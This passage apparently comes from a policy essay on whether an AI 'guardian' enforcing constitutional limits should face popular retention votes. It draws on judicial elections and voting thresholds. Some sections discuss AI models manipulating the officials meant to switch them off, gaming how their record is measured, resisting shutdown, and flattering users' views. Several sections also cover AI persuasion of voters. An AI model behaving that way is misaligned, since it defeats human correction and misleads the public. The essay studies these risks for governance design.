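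These results probably overstate what a guardian could do in a real campaign. The participants were paid volunteers, while most voters would not spend 14 minutes discussing a ballot question with a machine. The experiments also measured policy opinions and small donations, not votes. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which AI systems persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Campaigns are reportedly already using AI for two-way text conversations with voters. Hackenburg and colleagues' sources for this include a company's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election.

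Such conversations could help a guardian that had ruled correctly give voters the explanation that Iowans hardly heard in 2010. But a guardian that had misread the constitution could defend itself just as fluently, and the experiments give little reason to think voters would notice the error. The vote would then be least useful for removing a faulty guardian that argued well.

### Asking an AI how to vote

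Voters may get advice from an AI even when no one is campaigning. After Arizona voters removed three judges in 2026, Chief Justice Ann Timmer said artificial intelligence and social media posed challenges that the designers of the state's system could not have foreseen. She worried that people could ask an AI how to vote on the judges without looking further into whether a judge was fit to stay.

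Voters facing 57 judicial questions on a Maricopa County ballot might understandably ask a chatbot for advice. That advice could be better than what they use now. A summary of a judge's evaluation and main rulings would give them more information than a street sign calling her a bad judge.

It could also repeat the voter's own views. In Yang and colleagues' opinion test, the finished versions of all three small models sided with the user's stated beliefs more than 90 percent of the time. Someone who told such a model that he was angry about an abortion ruling, and then asked about the judge, might well get a recommendation that reflected his anger. The leading commercial models may do better, but the voter could not easily check.

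Another problem is that a chatbot advising voters about an AI guardian might be the same model as the guardian. If asked whether the guardian ruled correctly, it would tend to say yes because it would have decided the case the same way, even if it had no loyalty to the guardian or interest in the election. A voter who consulted it would mistake the same model's judgment for a second opinion.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that supply persuasive AI could sway a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A guardian's developer could do this in a vote on its own contract, and so could a competitor hoping to replace it.

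### What a campaign ban would have to cover

The law could forbid the guardian to campaign. A ban on advertisements and unsolicited messages to voters would be fairly easy to write. Published opinions are harder to regulate, because the guardian has to explain why it blocked something, and the explanation also defends its decision. Without explanations, voters would have to judge the guardian by whether they liked the result. But a guardian allowed to publish opinions of any length and number could use them to campaign.

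One compromise would allow one short opinion per ruling, with the same text for everyone and equal space for the losing side to reply. Hackenburg and colleagues' results offer some support for this, since limits on length and speed removed the AI's lead over well-prepared humans. But they tested conversations, and a carefully written document might work differently. An independent body could also check the factual claims in each opinion, because readers seem unlikely to catch the false ones.

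Copies of the guardian are the biggest gap in a rule that silences it. Such a rule would achieve little if the developer's chatbot ran on the same weights and discussed the vote with millions of people. If the rule also covered identical copies, the developer could avoid it by retraining the chatbot slightly. A rule covering every model the company makes would prevent customers from getting answers to even factual questions about their own ballot. A narrower rule could let those models give the text of the ruling, the reply and the date of the vote, but bar them from recommending how to vote.

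Any such rule would also have to account for the guardian's opponents. The three Iowa justices on the ballot in 2010 kept quiet while their opponents campaigned, and all three lost. If only the guardian and its copies had to stay silent, a president who wanted it gone could use another company's AI to argue with voters one at a time, and nothing of equal ability could answer.

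## Whether a popular vote strengthens accountability or defeats protection

Fair campaign rules would not settle whether voters should be able to dismiss a guardian at all. Americans have argued about who should control judges since before independence. One complaint in the Declaration of Independence was that King George had made judges depend on his will alone for their jobs and pay, and distaste for such judges led Vermont and Georgia to let voters elect some of theirs. Today, as Kim notes, voters in 43 states elect judges or vote on keeping them, although most scholars who write about the practice oppose it. The Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago describes a trade-off between judges' independence and impartiality and their democratic accountability.

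### Croley's majoritarian difficulty

Bickel had asked how a democracy could justify unelected judges, and Croley (1995), in *The Majoritarian Difficulty*, asked how a country committed to constitutional limits could justify elected ones.

As Kim restates the argument, American government is committed both to democracy, which gives all qualified members of the community an equal voice in decisions, and to constitutionalism, which protects individuals and minorities from some of those decisions. Courts are supposed to provide that protection. But a judge who needs a majority to stay on the bench may find it too risky to rule against a law the majority likes, because the people she would be protecting are too few to make up for the lost votes.

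The argument assumes that judges want to keep their jobs and expect voters to punish unpopular rulings. The studies of abortion and death penalty cases support this assumption for rulings that make good campaign advertisements. Kim replies that such punishment is rare, because most voters ignore the rulings and the rest mostly want judges to follow the law. But a judge who wrongly expects punishment will still give way, which weakens this reply. Kim accepts that many judges have given way, and hopes they will stop once they understand voters better.

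In *Economic Crisis and the Rise of Judicial Elections and Judicial Review*, Shugerman (2010) found that elected judges in the 1850s struck down many more state laws than appointed judges had in any earlier decade. They were also the first to justify judicial review as a defence of minorities against abusive majorities. In *Judicial Elections as Popular Constitutionalism*, Pozen (2010) admires this history but doubts that it makes the early elected courts counter-majoritarian. In his reading, reformers wanted judges who could defy legislators and party bosses when these stopped serving the public, so they made judges depend on voters instead. A public vote could likewise free an AI guardian from the president's control, but the guardian would still depend on the president's supporters.

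A third reply is that the problem is real but other institutions can reduce it. *Countering the Majoritarian Difficulty* (Frost and Lindquist, 2010) suggests that regular contact with federal judges, who have life tenure, can temper the pressure on elected state judges. Federal courts could similarly support an AI guardian of the two-term limit, because they could still hear a challenge to a third-term candidate after voters had retired the guardian. Its removal would then do less damage, provided that the courts acted in time and officials obeyed them.

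### The case for giving voters a say

Bonneau and Hall point out that state supreme court justices make policy whenever the law leaves them a choice. Those choices depend on someone's values, and Bonneau and Hall think voters are entitled to influence whose. They also think voters do this competently enough in contested partisan races. On this view, a judge does nothing wrong by considering public opinion when the law is unclear.

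This argument applies awkwardly to AI guardians because it depends on discretion. A guardian that enforces presidential term limits has very little, so voters would have little to hold it accountable for except mistakes. One that enforced equal protection would have much more, and voters would have a better claim to influence its decisions. But those are also the cases in which a majority is most likely to be deciding about other people's rights.

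Pozen considered judicial elections in light of popular constitutionalism, the view that the people, rather than judges, should have final authority over what their constitution means. Its supporters had said little about how this would work in practice. Civic education and protest take a long time, while cutting a court's budget or ignoring its rulings could destroy much of what makes courts useful. Pozen pointed out that most states already had a middle option in judicial elections. These let citizens check how judges read the constitution and give them a regular occasion to argue about it, but the court's judgments remain final.

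Pozen also thinks that elected judges will inevitably give some weight to public opinion where the law is ambiguous, and that anyone who supports elections has to defend this. He sees no good reason to hold elections if judges are meant to ignore the political consequences of their rulings.

Kim's respondents want judges to disregard public opinion, and they apparently want a vote so that they can remove unethical and incompetent judges. That seems a coherent purpose for an election, and it is close to what the designers of retention votes intended. Pozen's point still matters, because people can use the vote for other purposes, and judges know it.

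### Pozen's doubts

Pozen then argues that elections may harm popular constitutionalism as much as they help it. He says little about retention votes, but most of his doubts about contested races apply to them too.

One doubt about retention elections is that their results are hard to interpret. Judges sentence criminals and settle private disputes as well as interpreting the constitution, so nobody can tell whether a judge lost because of a constitutional ruling, a notorious trial or the judge's appearance. An AI guardian with a single task would largely avoid this problem, but it might not keep a single task for long. Rost expects that legislators who see a capable system do well will give it more duties, each by a democratic decision. After a few such decisions, a vote on the guardian would be as hard to interpret as a vote on a judge.

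He also worries that judicial campaigns are about the candidates when they should be about the constitution. Voters never decide the constitutional question themselves, and the livelier the campaign, the more they may come to believe that such questions belong to courts. In a campaign over an AI guardian, people could easily argue about whether they trust AI, or the company that built it, and hardly mention whether two terms are enough for a president.

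Pozen adds that legislatures have closer ties to the public than any court. They can hold hearings and gather information, and their members can promise to vote a certain way, which judges generally may not do. He concedes that legislatures don't always have the advantage, because the law in question may be very old, legislators may never have taken a position on the issue, or gerrymandered districts may have cut them off from the majority.

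*The Irony of Judicial Elections* (Pozen, 2008) argues that the more legitimate judicial elections become as elections, the more they undermine the distinctive role of courts. A retention vote that draws little interest mostly leaves judges alone but hardly holds them accountable. If voters care and take part, the vote holds judges accountable but undermines the court's role. Trying to improve a keep-or-retire vote on an AI guardian by involving more of the public would run into the same problem.

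### Waldron's objection to the blocking power

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron made the best-known recent case against judicial review in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). He assumes a society with a working elected legislature, decent courts, and citizens who take rights seriously but disagree in good faith about what those rights require. Under those conditions, he sees no good reason to expect judges to answer such questions better than legislators. Judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote, but only a handful of people take part, so everyone else loses an equal say. Pozen cites Waldron's contrast between the rich debates about rights in the British parliament and the sterile reasoning of American courts.

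This gives only limited support to a keep-or-retire vote. Waldron objects to the power to overrule elected representatives, and a guardian that faced voters every six years would still have that power between votes. His reasoning better supports a system that publishes its opinion but cannot block anything.

Waldron answers the fear of majority tyranny by distinguishing the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights are at stake. Losing a vote is not oppression by itself, but there is a danger of it when the majority votes down the rights of the people it outvotes, as opponents of same-sex marriage tried to do in Iowa.

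In the third-term case, the president's opponents would lose the vote, but the limit protects everybody, including supporters who may want to be rid of him in six years. A guardian of term limits mainly protects future majorities from the present one. Waldron's objection is also hard to apply here because he assumes that democratic institutions are working, and a president who wants to stay on unlawfully may be about to break them. His objection is much stronger against a guardian that decides what equality means.

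### Knowing better and having authority

The political scientist Robert Dahl spent much of *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) on guardianship, the old idea that people with superior knowledge and virtue should govern the rest. In Rost's summary, Dahl thought that no one could meet these requirements in practice, and that no identifiable group ever had. Rost notes that a superintelligence might meet the requirement for knowledge. It would also have to meet the requirement for virtue, because the public would need grounds to believe that it used its knowledge for their benefit.

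David Estlund's objection would apply even to a guardian that met both demands. He calls it a fallacy to infer "she is in charge" from "she knows best". A doctor may be right that a patient should stop drinking, but that doesn't entitle her to lock up his wine. Rost finds the same distinction in *State v. Loomis* (2016). In that case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial program's prediction of reoffending when sentencing, provided that the prediction came with warnings about its limits and did not decide the sentence.

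Both arguments support some kind of popular veto. If accuracy doesn't give a guardian the right to rule, its authority has to come from people, and it seems natural that they should be able to take it back.

But an AI guardian could claim authority as a court does, because a lawful procedure gave it a job under the constitution, rather than because it knows more than voters do. Estlund's point doesn't count against that claim, and it doesn't settle which people should hold the veto. If the country created the guardian's office by constitutional amendment, one could reasonably say that the people may withdraw its authority whenever they like by another amendment, but that a simple majority on one day has no special right to do so.

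### Lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in*, examine why governments have failed to last and why those reasons might not hold in future. Leaders grow old and die, and their successors see things differently. The economist Bryan Caplan thought this was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg found that without ageing, the average dictator would have ruled only about four years longer. Rulers also fall when soldiers and police stop obeying them. AI systems need not age, and a government that had automated its security forces would no longer depend on soldiers' obedience.

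Courts, like governments, change as members leave and people with different views replace them, but an AI guardian might never change unless someone changed it. Finnveden and colleagues describe ways to keep an AI institution from drifting, such as having many slightly different copies judge a question and following the majority. A sufficiently cautious institution could even keep its systems from any line of thought that might alter their values. These protections would make a guardian very hard to corrupt, but they would also make it hard to persuade with good arguments.

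Finnveden and colleagues define stability in a way that allows a compromise. An institution can be stable against everything except certain people's decisions, and they think it is plausibly good to have a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This may be the best argument for a keep-or-retire vote, because the public could still replace a guardian that bribery, gradual drift or an order from the president would not alter.

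Any exception for democratic change is also the obvious place to attack. If a simple majority is enough to trigger it, the guardian can resist a president only while he is fairly unpopular. An amendment also counts as democratic change, and Finnveden and colleagues do not say which they would choose.

Fear of lock-in is also a reason to shield a guardian from popular votes, since some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from becoming permanent. A term limit helps modestly by forcing a change of leader every eight years or so. If AI systems had taken over much of the work of soldiers and officials, a president who escaped the limit could be much harder to remove than a faulty guardian.

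### A president with 60 percent approval

Suppose a president in his second term has 60 percent approval and files to run again. The guardian applies the Twenty-second Amendment correctly and refuses to confirm him. A keep-or-retire vote, decided by a simple majority, is due before the filing deadline, and the president asks voters to retire the guardian.

If everyone votes and none of his opponents joins him, he needs more than five in six of his supporters to vote against the guardian. That is a lot, and plenty of people who approve of a president may not want him to have a third term. Kim's respondents disliked judges who bent the law for their side, but they knew what the judges sincerely believed. This president, though, would tell his supporters that the guardian was broken or that his enemies had built it. If 85 percent of his supporters and 5 percent of everyone else vote with him,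 the guardian loses with 53 percent against it.

It loses because it did its job. If it had let him run, he would have had no reason to campaign against it.

Without a vote, the guardian would have stayed, but so would one that had misread the law. For example, a vice president who served the last 20 months of someone else's term and then won an election can be elected once more under the amendment, because she served less than two years of the earlier term. If a guardian miscounted and unlawfully barred her, her supporters could do nothing about it.

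The table lists the main possibilities, assuming that people vote only on their opinion of the president. That assumption is unfair to many voters, but it makes clear where a vote helps. The table leaves out cases where the guardian correctly lets someone run, since these would seldom cause a dispute.

| President | What the guardian does | What voters do | Should it have stayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
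| Popular, has had two terms | Correctly blocks | Retire it | Yes |
| Popular, has had two terms | Lets the president run, because allies control it | Keep it | No |
| Popular, still eligible | Blocks by mistake | Retire it | No |
| Unpopular, has had two terms | Correctly blocks | Keep it | Yes |
| Unpopular, has had two terms | Lets the president run, because allies control it | Retire it | No |
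| Unpopular, still eligible | Blocks by mistake | Keep it | No |

Permanent tenure keeps the guardian in all six cases, which is right in two. The vote is right in three, but the cases are not equally likely or equally harmful.

A retention vote doesn't help against a guardian that a popular president controls, because most voters like what the guardian does. It does help if the president is unpopular, but voters could also stop him by electing someone else. Whether a vote is better than permanent tenure therefore depends mostly on what happens when the guardian blocks somebody popular. A vote then corrects the guardian's mistakes, which permanent tenure would leave in place, but it also destroys the guardian's protection in cases where the guardian is right.

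Suppose a guardian of the two-term limit is right in 19 of every 20 cases in which it blocks a popular president. A vote would remove a sound guardian 19 times for each time it removed a faulty one, so it would be worthwhile only if keeping a faulty guardian did more than 19 times as much harm as losing a sound one. If the guardian enforced a vaguer clause and was right in only 12 cases of 20, that threshold would fall to one and a half times. These numbers are invented, but the case for a vote seems weaker when the rule is clearer.

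### Wrongful removal and wrongful retention

Officials could reverse the removal of a sound guardian by restoring its stored weights, but the consequences would be harder to undo. The damage is small if the replacement also blocks the president from running. But if he can run and win because the replacement hasn't arrived yet or is more permissive, he controls the executive branch for four more years. Restoring the old guardian would then require help from people who have their jobs because it was removed.

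Retiring a guardian that protected minorities could do a different kind of harm. A later majority might restore the guardian, but a couple who had been unable to marry for six years would not get those years back.

Keeping a faulty guardian can also do serious harm, both to the candidates it wrongly bars and to their supporters. A mistake may last only a few weeks if a court can order the candidate's name onto the ballot. Giving voters the power of removal is most justified when nobody else can correct the mistake, because it could then continue indefinitely.

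Capture is worse than a mistake because whoever benefits from it will try to protect the guardian. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, objects, as Stanger does, that a developer can rewrite its model's rules on its own. It praises the document that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, but compares the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose tolerant policies did not bind his successors. A company with such power over a guardian could change the guardian's rulings after a takeover or a change of chief executive without breaking any rule.

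A public vote is a poor defence against this, because voters would see only the rulings and might be pleased with them. Even if they noticed and voted the guardian out, the same company might train its successor. The essay's more promising suggestion is an outside board of five to seven people with a contractual right to see internal deliberations, and possibly to delay a model's release by 90 days. Such a board could discover capture before an election, or tell voters what to look for.

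### Retiring the guardian or changing the rule

Voters might want to retire a guardian because it misreads the two-term limit, because they think the limit is a bad rule, or because they want the current president to stay. A keep-or-retire vote suits only the first complaint. People who think the limit is wrong should amend the constitution, which would give every later president the same freedom, including presidents they oppose. If nobody else enforces the limit, retiring the guardian suspends it only for the current president, without the broad support that an amendment needs.

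Waldron's sympathisers could fairly object that amendment is much too hard. Any 13 states can block one, and the 13 least populous together have less than 5 percent of the population. The states ratified the two-term limit in 1951, so hardly anyone alive today had a say in it. These are good reasons to make the constitution easier to amend, openly and for all its clauses, but weaker reasons to let a majority get around one clause by removing whatever enforces it.

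How hard a constitution is to amend affects the guardian's safety. Kim argues that state judges can risk unpopular rulings partly because state constitutions are fairly easy to change, so voters can override a decision without punishing the judge who made it, as Arizonans did over abortion in 2024. Voters who disliked a ruling on the Twenty-second Amendment would have no such option, so the guardian would be their easiest target. A keep-or-retire vote might therefore be safer in a state than nationally.

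Professional politicians also use procedures for purposes other than the intended one. Rost describes a European Union rule that lets national parliaments object when a proposed law deals with something better left to member states. In 2012, twelve parliaments used it against a proposal on the right to strike and other collective action, and most of their objections were political. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, saying it lacked support among governments. Voters would probably be no stricter than parliaments about using a procedure only for its intended purpose.

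### Whether voters could judge a more capable official

Rost's framework rules out any proposal to give an AI system a governing role unless the proposal meets all six requirements. The system's authority must be legitimate, and the system must be accountable. People must be able to correct it or shut it down, and they must have real means to contest what it does. Its powers must go no further than the task needs, and the rest of government must be able to cope if it fails.

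In this scheme, accountability requires an institution to be open about its reasoning and to justify itself to someone able to evaluate the answer, and it requires that someone be able to impose consequences. A central bank can be weak on one of these and strong on the others. It may be vague about its reasoning, but legislators with economists on their staff can still question its governor and check whether inflation is on target.

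A keep-or-retire vote provides only one of the three parts of accountability, the consequences. Rost argues that all three fail together if a system is vastly more capable than the people overseeing it, because each part depends on people being able to evaluate the system's performance for themselves. Voters could still dismiss such a system, but they would not know whether it deserved dismissal.

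Much depends on why people can't follow the AI guardian's reasoning. Sometimes they lack the tools to see inside a model, which better research could fix. Rost worries more deeply about reasoning that no human could follow even with full access to it.

People can sometimes judge results without understanding how an official reached them. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and they can check this from its record. Rost thinks this is the most promising defence of AI authority but doubts that it would hold if the AI were far more capable than people, since the system could foresee how they would measure its record and influence the measurements.

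The two-term guardian mostly avoids this problem because anyone can look up how many elections a president has won, however clever the model is. Voters could usually tell whether it was right, but they might retire it even when they knew it was. With a far more capable guardian of equal protection, even well-intentioned voters might be unable to tell a brilliant ruling from a disastrous one. Rost suggests confining such systems to areas where people can assess the outcomes.

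Rost builds these tests from theories of democracy, so a superintelligence might seem bound to fail them. Rost reasonably answers that existing institutions get mixed results, with central banks doing well on accountability and emergency powers doing badly on reversibility. The verdict on a superintelligence remains a thought experiment, however.

### When a vote would actually bind

A vote to retire a guardian accomplishes nothing if the guardian keeps running. Rost's test for corrigibility requires that identifiable human institutions have both the authority to override the system and the ability to use that authority.

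Rost sees three ways a superintelligence might meet this test. It might truly value accepting correction, which assumes that its developers have already worked out how to give it the right values. Its design might make escape impossible, but nobody has shown how to design such a capable system that way. Or it might be unable to resist, which contradicts the assumption that it is so capable. Rost leaves open a fourth possibility, that the system would conclude that it should accept correction because it needs people's trust.

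Limited ability is a good safeguard for a guardian that checks eligibility. The guardian only has to count terms and read a short amendment, so it doesn't need to be a model that could copy itself elsewhere or manipulate the officials who come to switch it off. Its builders should probably choose the least capable model that does the job well.

A harder question is whom an obedient guardian should obey. If it stops for anyone with access to the controls, the president can stop it without a vote. If it stops only after a valid vote, someone has to decide whether the vote was valid. Suppose the president's allies announce the guardian has lost by one point, while his opponents say two states were miscounted. If the guardian settled the dispute itself, it would be ruling on its own tenure. If it accepted whatever the certifying officials told it, the president would only need to control those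 officials.

*The Enlightened Absolutists* says that Claude's constitution is designed to keep the model open to human correction, but also instructs it to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, including by Anthropic. These instructions are usually compatible, but they conflict when the person ordering a shutdown is the one seizing power.

If people control the switch, the guardian doesn't have to choose. A court could certify the result, and election officials in each state could shut down their own copies. But people must then be willing to enforce the result. The essay cites Douglass North and Barry Weingast's account of England after 1688, in which the Crown kept its promises to lenders because Parliament controlled taxation and could credibly threaten to remove the king. A vote to keep the guardian would need similar backing. A president who lost that vote would still command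 the executive branch, and a guardian weak enough for officials to switch off after a lawful vote would also be too weak to stop him from switching it off in defiance of the result.

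## Voting rules between permanent tenure and a simple majority

Lawmakers have many options between a guardian nobody can remove and one that 51 percent of voters can dismiss in a day. They can change how many votes removal takes, when people vote and what happens after a no vote, though no voting rule can stop a president who ignores the result. Nearly any change that protects a sound guardian from removal also protects a faulty one, so a change is worth making only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

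### How many votes removal should take

The table shows which of the twelve state supreme court justices who lost between 1986 and 2025 would have kept their seats if removal had required 55 or 60 percent voting no. The vote shares from 1990 onwards come from Ballotpedia.

| Justice | State and year | Yes share | At 55 percent no | At 60 percent no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose Bird | California, 1986 | 34 | Loses | Loses |
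| Cruz Reynoso | California, 1986 | 40 | Loses | Too close to call |
| Joseph Grodin | California, 1986 | 43 | Loses | Stays |
| Walter Urbigkit | Wyoming, 1992 | 48.5 | Stays | Stays |
| David Lanphier | Nebraska, 1996 | 32.6 | Loses | Loses |
| Penny White | Tennessee, 1996 | 44.8 | Loses | Stays |
| Russell Nigro | Pennsylvania, 2005 | 49.0 | Stays | Stays |
| Marsha Ternus | Iowa, 2010 | 45.0 | Stays | Stays |
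| Michael Streit | Iowa, 2010 | 45.6 | Stays | Stays |
| David Baker | Iowa, 2010 | 45.9 | Stays | Stays |
| Thomas Kilbride | Illinois, 2020 | 56.5 | Stays | Stays |
| Yvonne Kauger | Oklahoma, 2024 | 49.8 | Stays | Stays |

A rule requiring 55 percent to remove a judge would have kept seven of the twelve, and a 60 percent rule would have kept nine or ten. Kilbride would also have stayed under an ordinary majority rule, since he lost only because Illinois requires 60 percent to vote yes.

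All three Iowa justices would have survived if removal had required 55 percent of the vote, Ternus only narrowly. She would still have lost if 194 of the nearly one million people who voted on her retention had switched from yes to no. The justices' opponents could surely have found those votes if they had known they needed them, but the higher bar might also have discouraged them from taking part. The recalculation assumes that everybody would have campaigned, ruled and voted the same way under a different rule, which is unlikely.

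A higher threshold seems mostly to prevent narrow defeats. It would have done much less to protect Bird, because California's campaign turned a large majority against her.

The lower-court results of November 2026 give only weak support for requiring 55 percent to remove a judge, because it is easy to find a threshold that fits five results after seeing them. Under that rule, the three Arizona judges who lost after passing their evaluations would have stayed, since between 50.2 and 51.3 percent voted against them, according to the Arizona Daily Star. Two Alaska judges, in whom an official council had found specific faults, would still have lost, with about 58 and 59 percent voting no in early returns reported by KNBA. A 60 percent rule would have kept all five.

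Suppose again that the president has 60 percent approval, and that 5 percent of everyone else joins him in voting to remove the guardian of the two-term limit. If removal takes a simple majority, he needs the votes of 80 percent of his own supporters. If it takes 55 percent of the vote, he needs 88 percent of them, and if it takes 60 percent, he needs 97 percent, which hardly any politician could get. The 60 percent rule does harm if an unpopular president's allies have captured the guardian, because just over 40 percent of voters could then keep it in service, and even an unpopular president may have that many supporters.

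Lawmakers could also count the no votes as a share of all ballots cast, including those that skip the question, which is close to Japan's rule. About 542,000 Iowans voted against Ternus, which was 55 percent of those who answered but 48 percent of the 1.13 million who cast ballots. Under this rule, she and her two colleagues would have kept their seats. Bird would still have lost, because almost everyone who cast a ballot in her election also voted on whether to keep her. This rule makes it hard for a small, motivated group to remove an official while most people pay no attention. It also makes it nearly impossible to remove a faulty official whom few people have heard of.

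### Time between votes

A longer term gives voters fewer chances to remove a sound guardian, but it also keeps a faulty one in place longer. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time, the next vote is on average three years away with a six-year term and six years away with a twelve-year term. A controversial ruling has a one-in-three chance of falling in the two years before a vote with a six-year term, and a one-in-six chance with a twelve-year term.

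Longer terms don't remove electoral pressure on judges. Pennsylvania's trial judges face voters only every ten years, yet they gave longer sentences as their elections approached.

AI models are also replaced much more often than judges. If each of a guardian's models lasted only as long as GPT-4o did as ChatGPT's default, the guardian would use about five models in six years. Officials would then have to either keep an ageing model in service until the vote or replace most versions without a vote. Independent tests of every new version would matter more than the exact length of the term.

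### Waiting after a disputed ruling

The law could forbid a vote on the guardian for some time after the guardian blocks something. Iowa's election schedule created roughly this situation by accident. The justices who faced voters 19 months after *Varnum* got 45 or 46 percent. David Wiggins got 54.5 percent after 43 months, and Mark Cady, Brent Appel and Daryl Hecht got 64 or 65 percent in 2016, after seven and a half years. The later justices also faced weaker opposition, so time alone doesn't explain the recovery. The 2016 results were still somewhat below the 69 to 73 percent that Iowa justices got in 2020.

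A second example comes from Arizona, where Justice John Lopez wrote the 2024 abortion ruling but did not face voters until 2026. Two other justices, Clint Bolick and Kathryn King, faced them only seven months after the ruling. The Downballot, an elections newsletter, reported in the month before Lopez's retention vote that liberals had not campaigned heavily against him. He kept his seat, but by then the state's abortion-rights measure had undone the ruling's effect.

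A delay would suit the two-term limit particularly well. If nobody could vote on the guardian until a year after it refused to confirm a candidate, the presidential election would usually be over, and the president could not use the vote to get onto the ballot. The vote would also come too late to help a vice president whom the guardian had wrongly barred, so she would need a court that could act within weeks. The law would also have to limit the number of postponements, because otherwise a guardian could avoid a vote indefinitely by blocking something shortly before each one.

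### Two votes with an election between them

A law on guardians could copy Iowa's two-stage amendment process and retire a guardian only if voters rejected it twice, two years apart.

Retention election results suggest that a drop in a judge's support is often temporary. Outside Illinois and excluding Oklahoma's separate criminal appeals court, Ballotpedia lists sixteen justices who kept their seats with less than 60 percent of the vote and later faced voters again. Fourteen did better the next time, and the sixteen gained an average of between seven and eight percentage points.

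Chance explains some of this, because an ordinary result usually follows an unusually bad one, but a second vote is meant to filter out a single bad year. The list also leaves out justices who retired before facing another vote.

Suppose a single vote would retire 40 of every 100 sound guardians and 70 of every 100 faulty ones. If retirement required two such votes, and the votes were independent, 16 of the sound guardians and 49 of the faulty ones would be retired. The second vote would therefore keep 24 sound guardians and 21 faulty ones in office. Requiring it is hardly worthwhile if faulty guardians are as common as sound ones, but well worthwhile if they are rare.

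Real votes would not be independent, since many of the same people would vote for the same reasons. The guardian would also have to stay in service between votes. If officials could suspend it after the first vote, a president who wanted a third term would only need to win once.

### A successor on the ballot

Alaska's two defeated judges could stay for 90 days after the election, but KNBA reported that the council would probably not meet to nominate replacements until early May. The courts planned to use retired judges in the meantime.

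Naming a tested successor on the ballot would close such a gap for a guardian. Voters would be less likely to replace a sound guardian with a worse one by accident, but more likely to do it deliberately. An independent commission could reduce the second risk by choosing the successor at the start of each term, before anyone knew which dispute would matter. The choice would be out of date by the end of a long term, but the commission would have had less reason to favour anyone.

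Removals may also provoke more removals. After Arizona's justices kept their seats in 2024, a spokesman for the campaign that defended them told Riley that any replacement chosen by the Democratic governor would have had "a target on their back" at the next vote. A named successor would face the same threat from the losing side, perhaps sooner.

### Combining a vote with a review

A review could decide whether to hold a vote at all. Arizona's Proposition 137, which legislators put on the ballot in 2024, would have worked this way. Judges would have faced voters only after a negative finding from the performance commission, a felony conviction, a conviction for fraud or dishonesty, or a personal bankruptcy or foreclosure. Other judges could have stayed until the retirement age of 70.

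Under that rule, the three judges who lost in 2026 would have stayed off the ballot, since all had favourable evaluations, as Ohm (2026) notes in *Three Arizona judges poised for rare losses in retention elections*. But nearly every other judge in the state would have stayed off it too, because all 82 had passed. A rule that almost never sends a judge to the ballot comes close to permanent tenure, and whoever appoints the reviewers controls which judges face a vote. The proposition would have given the legislature an appointee on the commission.

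Alaska's voters make the final decision, and its council only advises them. The council also screens candidates before the governor appoints them, and its director, Susanne DiPietro, says this is why it so rarely advises against a sitting judge. She may be right that careful screening produces good judges, but the council is also partly evaluating its own earlier screening. The people who approve an AI guardian should probably not also decide later whether it has failed.

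The review could also come after the vote. Suppose 54 percent vote to retire the guardian. It stays in service while a panel of randomly chosen citizens, helped by independent testers, takes 60 days to decide whether the guardian misapplied its rule. If it did, officials replace it. In the third-term case, the panel would mainly have to check how many elections the president had won, so it would be hard for his allies to invent a fault.

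Because a no vote would only open a review, lawmakers could set a low threshold for it, perhaps 30 percent. A minority that the guardian had wronged could then get a hearing, which it could never do if removal took a majority. But a weak or captured panel might clear a faulty guardian, and voters would have no way to overrule it. For a guardian of equal protection, the panel would also have to decide what equality requires, so the review would only move that dispute from the voters to the panel.

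### How voters have treated changes to the rules

Arizonans rejected Proposition 137, with 77.7 percent voting against it. Neither side ran a dedicated campaign, although Democrats often mentioned the measure in their broader messaging. Cathy Sigmon of Gavel Watch told Riley that people in Arizona dislike losing their powers. That probably explains part of the opposition, but the measure would also have cancelled the results of the retention votes on the same ballot. Even voters who liked the idea of a performance test could have objected to that.

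Kansans faced roughly the opposite choice in August 2026. The Kansas Legislature's *Proposed Constitutional Amendment* (2025) summarises a plan to have voters elect supreme court justices directly instead of having them appointed. Supporters said that this would give the public a direct voice and that lawyers had too much influence over the nominating commission. KMUW's *Kansas voters reject electing state Supreme Court justices as constitutional amendment fails* (2026) quotes Lawton Nuss, a former chief justice, who warned that donors "expect something from their investment". The amendment lost by about 61 to 39 percent.

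Arizonans refused to give up most of their votes on judges, and Kansans refused to replace their system with contested elections. Both groups may think that retention votes strike about the right balance. They may also have preferred whatever rule they already had, or distrusted the Republican legislators who proposed both changes. In Kansas, school funding probably influenced the vote along with abortion, since a large teachers' union opposed the amendment.

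After Arizona voters removed three judges in November 2026, Chief Justice Ann Timmer called the retention system "broken" and said she would form a committee to study the results and propose changes before 2028. Her early ideas include longer terms and requiring a higher share of no votes to remove a judge. According to KJZZ, changes to how the state assesses judges are also under discussion.

A 52 percent threshold for removal would have saved all three judges. But the retention system is part of the state constitution, so any change has to pass the legislature and then win a public vote. Timmer called it "a heavy lift". She also faces a retention vote in 2028, which opponents will no doubt mention. Raising the threshold would take much less away from voters than Proposition 137 would have, so the defeat of that measure doesn't prove hers would fail.

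An AI guardian's designers should expect the first voting rule to last, since voters seem reluctant to change such rules. They should also put it where a legislature cannot easily change it. If an ordinary law set the threshold at 60 percent, a president's allies could lower it to 50 just before the vote.

### Voting on the specification instead

The public could decide what developers train the guardian to do, without changing its tenure. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks such schemes by how much power they give the public. At level 0, a company or government decides alone. At level 1, it consults the public but is not bound by the answers. At level 2, the public's decision takes effect unless the company uses a veto procedure it set out beforehand. Level 3 removes the veto. At level 4, binding decision processes start automatically under conditions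 fixed in advance, and at level 5 the public also controls when and how these processes run.

A judicial retention election would be at about level 4, since it happens on schedule and nobody can veto the result, but it decides only whether one judge stays. Public influence over specifications has covered a much broader subject at a much lower level.

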